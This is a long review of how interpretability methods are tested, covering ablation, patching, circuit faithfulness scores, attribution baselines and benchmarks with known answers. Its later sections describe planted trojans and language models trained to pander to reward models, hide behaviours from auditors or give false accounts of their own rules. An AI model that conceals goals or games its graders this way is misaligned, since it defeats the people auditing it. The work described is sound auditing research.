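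Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability score is much like balanced accuracy, since only half of its test passages activate the entry. In this example, a test set with 50 inactive passages would usually contain none of the 10 with false labels. Heap and colleagues' score is an area under the ROC curve, another type of measure that failed. Labels that are much too broad could therefore score well in both random and trained systems, and hide a real difference in how precisely the entries respond. Nobody has shown that this explains the near-ties, but it would be easy to check by repeating the comparisons with one of the five better measures. Some of the problem comes from the sampling rather than the formula. Correlation passed when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs evenly, but failed when they drew half the sample from the neuron's strongest activations, as researchers often do to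 save money.

### What a random comparison can settle

Defenders of these methods can reply that random networks receive real text or images and pass on much of the structure, so a method that finds structure in them may be working correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees. Its parts-of-speech probes did no better on the first layers of BERT than on random networks, and the paper took this to mean that the information was already in the words, not that those layers lacked it. The mistake is to credit the network with structure that came from the input. How much a random comparison reveals about the source of the structure depends on what the researcher randomises.

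| Comparison | What stays the same | What a higher score for the original suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed something |
| Layers random, embeddings trained | The trained word vectors | The layers added to what the words supply |
| One block of layers random | All other layers | That block contributes |
| Partly trained network | What it learned early on | Later training contributed |
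| Labels random (control task) | The network and the probe | The probe isn't only memorising |
| Parts of an SAE frozen | The trained network | Learning those parts of the SAE helps |

There is more than one way to randomize all of a network's weights. Heap and colleagues made most of their random models by drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures, these models resembled the trained model more than its actual starting point did, probably because training changes the overall size of the weights. A researcher who compared a trained model only with its starting point might mistake this difference in size for learned structure. These comparisons usually take little enough compute to run several, since those that alter the network don't require retraining it and 20 random versions are enough to reach the 5% significance level.

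Beating a random network is still a weak test, as the same paper says. It shows that training affected the score, but a trained network differs from a random one in many ways, any of which could be responsible. It also doesn't show which of several rival explanations is right. For Lee and colleagues' translation neuron, the labels "doctors" and "males" would beat a random network by the same margin, because they apply to the same people in the training sentences.

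## Tests that intervene on the network or its inputs

The claim that part of a network produces a behaviour implies predictions about what happens when someone removes or replaces that part. The part is necessary for the behaviour if removing only that part makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if the behaviour remains after a researcher removes everything else. Neither property implies the other. A car needs a working battery to start, but the battery alone isn't enough. In a building with two staircases, either one is enough to get out, so neither is necessary.

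A researcher who removes part of a network has to replace its output with some other value, because the later layers still need an input. She can use zero, the part's average output over a set of inputs (mean ablation), or its output on some other input (resample ablation, another name for activation patching). The choice affects what she removes. For example, using an average over similar sentences removes whatever differs between the sentences and keeps whatever they share.

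### Scoring a circuit

Researchers usually report sufficiency as the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers. A common version, which Samuel Marks and colleagues used in 2024, is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ measures performance, averaged over many prompts. It is often the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it performs no better than the fully ablated model.

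A made-up model shows how much depends on the ablation. The model has to choose between two names, and its logit difference is

$$m = 4NG + R.$$

Component $N$ indicates which name is right, $G$ signals that a name should come next, and $R$ contributes a small amount on its own. On ordinary prompts $N = 1$, $G = 1$ and $R = 0.5$, so $m(M) = 4.5$. A researcher proposes that $N$ alone is the circuit.

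| Ablation | Replacement values of $N$, $G$, $R$ | $m(\varnothing)$ | $m(C)$ | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts that favour neither name | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Values from a prompt with the opposite answer | −1, 1, −0.5 | −4.5 | 3.5 | 0.89 |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two scores agree because the formula subtracts $m(\varnothing)$. A plain ratio $m(C)/m(M)$ would have given 0.89 and 0.78. Zero ablation gives 0 because it also removes $G$, which has the same value on every prompt and so survives the other two ablations. $N$ is sufficient for choosing between the names once the model is going to produce one, but not for getting the model to produce one.

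The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which examines how models process temporarily ambiguous sentences, one circuit scored 3.48 and another 0.07. A circuit can outperform its model if the ablation removes components that work against the right answer.

### The indirect-object circuit

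The best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, does this. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

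They claimed that 26 heads are responsible for most of this behavior, in three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output, replacing each head's contribution along one route at a time and measuring how the logit difference changed.

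"Interpretability in the Wild" tested sufficiency by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average over sentences of the same form containing three unrelated names. The circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, measured as a plain ratio. The MLPs kept running throughout the test, and the model fails at the task if all the MLPs after the first are removed. These heads are therefore roughly sufficient when the MLPs are intact.

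Wang and colleagues knew that a circuit can score well and still omit a parallel route, the problem of overdetermination. They therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit $C$ contains everything the model $M$ uses, then knocking the same set of heads $K$ out of both should have the same effect, so

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$, where $F$ is the average logit difference. It was small when they chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found a set with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. They reported that the circuit had failed the most demanding version of their test.

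"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit that left out several classes of heads. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so anyone relying on faithfulness alone would have preferred this worse explanation. Removing random heads or whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, then repeating that name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this on new inputs by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.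 The result is still good evidence for the outline of the explanation, because the prediction could easily have failed.

### How much the 87% depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit again with small changes to the method. They list six choices a researcher has to make, including what to ablate, at which words, and what to put in its place. They also compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same choices.

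Wang and colleagues described a circuit of connections between attention heads at particular words, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, which matches the claim better, and the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt rather than with averages, and fell again when they ablated at every word. Scores rose when they computed the averages over more sentences.

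The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit recovers 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. Scores varied widely across prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit and the model behave differently on many prompts.

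Some of these choices have a right answer; for example, a claim about connections needs a test on connections. Others, such as zero or mean ablation, depend on what the researcher wants to explain, as with $N$ and $G$. Miller and colleagues found a clear example in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input, so resampling does no harm there, but zero ablation breaks the program. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model because the reference answer was based on zero ablation while the methods used resampling. When Miller and colleagues made the ablations consistent and applied all three methods to connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

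So the 87% depends on both the circuit and the ablation used to test it. It can be compared with another paper's figure only if both papers used the same ablation.

### Components that take over

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had been doing something else or very little, began to copy the name. The team guessed that GPT-2 had learned this from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

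McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport an athlete played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output contributes to the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else unchanged. Its total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that logit when the later layers can respond.

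One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information they need. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs normally push down the preferred token, and these now pushed less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there contributes 2.0, a researcher who ablates it will typically see something like

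$$\underbrace{-0.6}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{-2.0}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{1.4}_{\text{compensation}} .$$

A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing in the intact network. McGrath and colleagues even suggest that other components are more likely to compensate for the loss of more important ones. But the total effect is the right measurement for a developer who wants to delete a harmful ability, because she needs to know what the network will do after the deletion, including any compensation.

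### Patches that open a new route

Compensation can make an active component look idle. Patching can also make an idle component look active, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their subject is patching along a single direction. The researcher takes an activation $h$, measures how far it extends along a direction $v$ of length 1, and changes only that amount to match the activation $h'$ from another input:

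$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v .$$

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

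Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch used the variation in the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second unit, while the third unit, which normally carries the signal, kept its old value. Yet the output is what a researcher would expect if she had found the direction that carries $x$.

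Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in the indirect-object task. The name movers avoid either the first or the second name, depending on a signal from the S-inhibition heads. This signal has two values, so one direction could carry it. The researchers trained a direction to control the signal in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. They trained another in the residual stream just after that layer, through which the signal has to pass. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference when it reversed the signal. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average.

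| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The three patches have similar effects in the residual stream. In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output eliminates most of the effect, and replacing the MLP's entire activation makes the model slightly more confident in its original answer. Such directions should be common, because at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions inside this MLP have no effect on its output. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

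The same mechanism may explain why, in earlier work, a small change to a layer's weights could make a language model state a new fact even if the layer didn't seem to store the old one. Makelov and colleagues showed that these edits are approximately equivalent to interventions along one direction, and that they stop working without the disconnected part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the inventors of the method that trained the directions, object to calling any of this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the third unit, which is the obviously correct direction in the copying network, also fails the test. If the researcher removes its disconnected part, the patch changes the output from 1 only to 1.8, not to 5.

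The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the formula for patching requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction, shortened and rescaled in the same way, becomes the same direction, so the test still can't distinguish them in this tiny network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units swaps the roles of the two directions.

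On the real model, Wu and colleagues rely on a different measure, how often a patch changes which name the model ranks higher. The MLP patch did so in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% for the residual stream in their own replication. They take this to mean that the patch found nothing, so there was no illusion to explain. They add that a large percentage reduction in the logit difference needn't change the model's answer, since a right answer with a probability of 0.505 could lose half its lead and still rank first. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three with effects of this size would together reverse the answer.

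Wu and colleagues are right that the direction is a real property of the network and that researchers should expect much higher scores before announcing a discovery. The label "illusion" matters less than what someone claims based on the patch. The MLP direction shifts the output, which supports a modest claim about control, but the −8% result and the result with random weights both contradict the claim that the MLP normally carries the signal. Patching the whole component is an easy check that would have caught this mistake.

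### Hypothesis tests and unstable circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced informal judgements about circuits with three statistical tests:

- equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit is as likely to outperform the model as the model is to outperform the circuit;
- independence: once someone knocks out the circuit, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the performance of the full model;
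- minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a random connection that the researchers have added to it.

The tests covered two circuits that programmers had written into small models and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones. Both hand-written circuits passed all three tests. Of the discovered circuits, one for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, for identifying indirect objects and predicting a later year, failed all three. For two of the circuits, deleting 20% of the connections made little difference.

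The equivalence test is oddly strict because it counts how often the circuit beats the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that was 0.01 worse on every prompt would fail even though it recovered 99.7% of a logit difference of 3.56. But a circuit passes these tests whenever no violation is detected in the data, so passing is easier with fewer prompts. The failures show that the discovered circuits aren't ideal, though Shi and colleagues still found them far better than random subnetworks.

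All these tests start from a finished circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) instead examines whether a method finds the same circuit when rerun on slightly different data. It tests a popular family of fast methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with three standard tasks. These methods estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, average the estimates over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring connections.

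The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Resampling the original data with replacement gave an average overlap of 0.561, about what two circuits of 25 connections each would have if they shared 18. Overlap was higher with fresh datasets of the same kind (0.790) and with paraphrased prompts (0.799).

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2, the exact effect of a connection varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. The fast estimates varied more, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean.

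Changing the settings had a bigger effect than changing the data. On the later-year task in one Llama model, two configurations produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only 3, yet their outputs differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of prompts. This is strong evidence that a good score doesn't identify a unique circuit. The equally small overlaps on the indirect-object task are less informative because those circuits, which had 3 to 12 connections, were poor explanations of the model, disagreeing with it on at least 69% of prompts.

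Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across 100 or more resamples. They acknowledge that their measure counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by connections that come and go. They also caution that some of the instability may be ordinary noise, which better estimates would reduce, rather than proof that several circuits are equally correct.

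It is hard to tell whether new techniques are improving when they are tested in different ways. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of four tasks and five models. One track tests methods for finding circuits. It scores faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes, so a method can't win by choosing a convenient size. The other track tests methods for finding the part of an activation that holds a particular variable. It scores a method by intervening on the part the method picks out and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as it should.

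On the second track, directions trained with knowledge of the variable did best, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. This benchmark result concerns only one use of SAEs, but the comparison with neurons is important because they are an obvious alternative to SAE features.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the benchmark. In the circuit track, entrants improved their scores by combining several methods and by discarding components whose contribution was unstable, which fits the evidence on variance. In the other track, non-linear methods improved scores substantially, but these gains are harder to interpret because Sutter and colleagues found that non-linear maps can fit an algorithm even to a random network. A shared benchmark makes scores comparable, but it doesn't show that they measure the right thing.

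### Deleting pixels and words

Feature attributions can be tested in similar ways. In the deletion test, a researcher removes the pixels or words that an attribution ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how quickly the model's confidence in its answer falls. A steep fall suggests that the model needed those inputs. In the insertion test, the researcher starts from a blank input and restores the highest-ranked parts first, which is closer to a test of sufficiency.

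Deleted pixels need a replacement, or baseline, just as ablated components do. Covering a bird's head with grey squares produces a picture unlike any in the training data, and the network might become less confident because the picture is strange rather than because the head mattered. Text has the same problem, since deleting "not" and "good" from "the film was not good" leaves "the film was", and a model trained on complete reviews has rarely been given such fragments.

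Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining to deal with this. The researcher deletes the pixels that the attribution ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The new network has been trained on images with gaps, so unfamiliarity can no longer explain a fall in accuracy, but it may use different features from the original. Suppose a bird's beak and its feet each identify the species, and the original network uses only the beak. A correct attribution ranks the beak first, but once the beak is deleted, the retrained network learns to use the feet and loses no accuracy. The attribution then looks wrong even though it described the original network correctly. The shape of the gaps can also help the new network classify the image, since a bird-shaped hole still shows the bird's outline. Retraining therefore tests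 how much information the deleted pixels held for the task, which may not be the information the original network used.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, kept the original network and instead varied what replaced the deleted pixels. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with an image classifier and over 2,000 photographs, filling the gaps with noise, a single colour, shuffled pixels and other baselines. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline, so anyone could make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable one.

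They proved that the conflict exists even for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If two pixels have weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 1, setting a pixel to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, which is 10 for the first pixel and 3 for the second. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by half the weight on average, which is 0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second. With a zero baseline, the best possible attribution multiplies gradients by pixel values, and several other popular methods do equally well. With added noise, the plain gradient is best. The zero baseline measures how much a pixel contributed compared with black, while added noise measures how sensitive the output is to that pixel.

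Insertion gave steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues think this is misleading. About 80% of an insertion score accumulates while the picture is still mostly baseline and very unlike a real photograph, whereas most of a deletion score accumulates early, when the picture is nearly intact.

In tests, no existing baseline did well on both how much information it removes and how natural the resulting images are for the network. This includes filling the gaps with realistic content. The proposed alternative is an artificial image designed to produce zero activation in the network's second-to-last layer, so that it contains no evidence for any label. It improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it, and each network needs its own image. The experiments cover only images, though the argument about linear models isn't specific to pixels.

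### Stating the assumptions

Each of these problems involves an assumption that the measurement didn't test: that no other head would take over, that the patch used the normal route, or that a grey square only removes information. In May 2026, Lin and Liu proposed in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* requiring researchers to state such assumptions. They take the idea from econometrics, where a paper that makes a causal claim has to explain why the data support it.

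They want the abstract to state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, which strategy supports it. The main text would list the assumptions by number, with evidence for each. For every core assumption, the paper would give a test, an analysis of what follows if it is false, or a description of the result that would count against it. The paper would also discuss how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

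Lin and Liu's evidence is an audit of ten well-known papers. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. By their count, none tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it, and eight relied at least partly on a score such as faithfulness where they needed an argument about causes. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no dedicated sections. The auditors counted 19 or 26 papers that used a score in this way, depending on how they settled disagreements.

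The second audit gives weak support because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract is unlikely to show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The coders' agreement on how much a paper had disclosed was also poor, at 0.26 on a scale where chance would give 0. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately and don't claim that those papers represent the field.

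Their leading example, the indirect-object paper, is also less damning than they suggest. They mark it as having no test that could have counted against it, but Wang and colleagues devised a completeness test and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version. Makelov and colleagues later relied on that circuit, rather than overturning it, to argue that the MLP in layer 8 wasn't part of the normal route.

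Lin and Liu consider three objections to their rule. The first is that interpretability is engineering, and they reply that the rule applies only to papers that make causal claims. The second is that formal disclosure is premature, and they reply that the assumptions are there whether or not anyone writes them down. The third, and most serious, is that authors could satisfy the rule with boilerplate. Assumptions are easy to list, and adding "we assume that no parallel pathway exists" to a paper does not make its claims better supported. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should learn to recognise empty statements, which puts a lot of trust in reviewers.

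The requirement that a claim be refutable is the part of the proposal most worth adopting, and it is harder to satisfy with boilerplate. Wang and colleagues found that other heads could replace the name movers by removing the name movers. If they had merely declared that no other heads could do so, they would have been wrong.

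## Tests on systems where the right answer is known

Researchers have little to check an ablation study's result against except more ablations. To test a method against a known answer, they can build a model with a known mechanism, flaw or goal, then apply the method themselves or give it to other people, and see whether it leads to the right explanation.

How much researchers know about a test system depends on how they made it. If they wrote an algorithm into the weights, they know the mechanism. If they trained in a behaviour, they can confirm that the model shows it, but not how the network produces it. Other studies take an ordinary trained model and rely on a known fact about the data, such as where a protein binds on a strand of DNA. The model may not use that fact, because it can predict well without using the true cause. For example, a model that predicts from aerial photographs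 which fields will flood may respond only to the willows that grow beside rivers, and not to the rivers that cause the floods. A heat map that highlights the willows would then be faithful to the model but fail a test that treats the river as the right answer, while a map that highlights the river would pass despite being wrong about the model.

### Algorithms written into the weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. One program reads a string of letters and gives, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, an MLP writes 1 wherever there is an "x" and 0 elsewhere, giving 1, 0, 0, 1, and an attention head then averages those numbers over the current and earlier positions. The 0-or-1 marker and the average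 each have their own dimension in the residual stream. The model's other attention layer and MLP do nothing, so a method that placed them in the circuit would be wrong.

Compiled models look very different from trained networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features overlap. They therefore trained new transformers to follow a chosen circuit. During training, they made the same swaps that researchers use to test causal abstraction and penalised the network whenever its output after a swap differed from the algorithm's.

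Components outside the intended circuit still affected the output, even in networks that passed every swap, so the researchers also swapped those components and penalised any change in the output. The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

Gupta and colleagues then scored five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models by how well each ranked the circuit's connections above the rest. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. In an earlier comparison against circuits that people had worked out by hand, the two methods had performed about equally. A fast gradient-based method did poorly, but a refined version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

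Some of this ranking may come from how they made the models. The gradients in these networks are very small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right answer, and small gradients would handicap the methods that use them. The known circuit also depends on the type of intervention. Components outside it have almost no effect under swaps or mean ablation, but some have an effect under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues found the same problem in a compiled model, where the reference answer changed with the type of ablation.

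### Planted cues and trojans

Image classifiers often pick up shortcuts, such as a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such shortcuts in training images. They added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class, and trained other models on images with stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and required more than 85% of them to switch to the cue's class. They treated models for which fewer than 10% switched as sound and used them for comparison.

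On tagged X-rays, the flawed model's heat maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to the correct map, which highlights only the tag. Two unrelated images score close to 0. But the sound model ignored the tag, and its maps of tagged X-rays still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same target. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

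Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some received a warning about possible spurious cues. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps, the most influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user supplies. The table gives the median ratings.

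| | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3, so people hesitated but did not reject it. Only people given both TCAV and a warning rejected it. Since TCAV tests concepts the user names, it suits someone who already suspects a particular flaw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on cues the user doesn't know about.

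A trojan is a planted link between a trigger and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier by altering a tiny share of its training data. A smiley-face sticker anywhere in a picture made the model label the picture a bullfrog, and a real fork in the scene sometimes made it choose the label "cicada". Other triggers were visual styles, such as the texture of jelly beans.

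They first tried 16 attribution methods on images that contained a sticker, and most struggled to do better than an edge detector at highlighting it. The test was generous, because someone looking for an unknown trojan wouldn't have such images. They then tried nine methods that need no examples and generate pictures that provoke the wrong output. A thousand people saw these pictures and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method raised the average success rate above 50%, and none worked in general when the trigger was a style. Combining all nine did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. A real investigator has no list of eight options, so even these figures probably overstate how useful the methods are for debugging.

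### Hidden goals

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a language model. They had trained it to pander to reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training, and then to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

SAEs were one of several techniques used in the game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the goal by inspecting active features. The study also used two prompting tricks, making the model write the user's next message and having it continue plain text outside the chat format. Both can expose things that a model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. The game showed that an audit of this kind can succeed, but with four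 teams and several techniques, it could not establish how much each tool contributed. Participants also cannot repeat the game once they know the answer.

Later benchmarks use AI agents as investigators because an agent can start each investigation afresh. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from disclosing it when asked. An agent questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

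With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that examine or change activations helped only on some targets. On models trained with documents and the weaker anti-confession training, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger anti-confession training, they lowered it by 3 or 4 points. Steering towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they hadn't been trained for, and these false confessions misled the agent.

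SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target, though they made a large difference in one case. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent's successes rose from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs after the SAE showed features for AI governance and the agent asked about policy. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in words, led to 14 successes on the same model, and the best prompting tools led to 15. In another case, SAE features pointed to competitive programming, closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. A tool can therefore produce the right evidence and still fail to improve an audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

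A tool can also seem useful when the model would have given the answer anyway. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around this problem. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a planted rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation based on other facts, and some to give no explanation. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

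Their argument for controlling what the model says about itself is partly mathematical. Let $a_{\text{without}}$ be the best accuracy that anyone could achieve on new cases from the ten decisions and the model's own explanation, and $a_{\text{with}}$ the best accuracy once the tool's output is added. Zhong and colleagues prove that the tool's benefit has a ceiling:

$$a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}} \le \sqrt{I/2} .$$

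The quantity $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about the decision beyond what the investigator already has. If the model's output already gives its rule fully and accurately, $I$ is zero even for a perfect tool.

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words as if they came from the last layer, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores tracked which facts affected the decision, while the other tools' outputs mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values.

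### Binding sites in DNA

Transcription factors are proteins that help control genes by attaching to DNA, usually at short patterns of letters called motifs. Biologists train networks to predict whether a factor will bind to a stretch of DNA, then use attribution to look for the motif. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) tested five attribution methods on three such networks and five factors, using a database of motifs that other researchers had located by experiment.

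The methods ranked positions differently for the same predictions. For every pair of methods, the average correlation between rankings was below 0.4. Even for the two that agreed most, fewer than half of the positions in either top 20 were in both. A biologist's result therefore depends heavily on which method they use. The disagreement doesn't prove that all but one of the methods are wrong, because different methods can answer different questions, as Picard and colleagues showed for linear models.

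The researchers tested whether the methods found motifs by taking the highest-scoring stretch of the right length in each sequence and measuring its overlap with the known motif, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. On one of the networks, the typical overlap was above 0.5 for CTCF, a factor with a long, clear motif. It was between 0.2 and 0.4 for MAX, which they had also chosen as an easy case, and for GATA1, whose motif is only about six letters long. For SP1 and TBP it was close to zero.

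SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a network could predict binding fairly well from the mix of letters. The attributions would then miss the motif because the network doesn't use it. Zhou, Huang and Li recognise that networks can take such shortcuts. When they masked the positions that each method ranked highest, the network's confidence for these two factors stayed high. They read this as a sign that no method had found what the network relies on, but confidence could also stay high if the network relied on the overall mix of letters, since no short stretch would then matter much. The overlap scores are therefore good evidence that these attributions can't be trusted to locate SP1 and TBP sites, but much weaker evidence that they misdescribe the network.

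Published work rarely exposes such failures. The researchers had a language model extract information from 3,575 papers on genomics and interpretable machine learning, and checked 100 of them by hand. By this count, 86% of the papers used only one method, nearly half judged the explanations by eye, and fewer than 3% tested them in a laboratory. Most reported one to three successes, usually without saying how many cases they examined.

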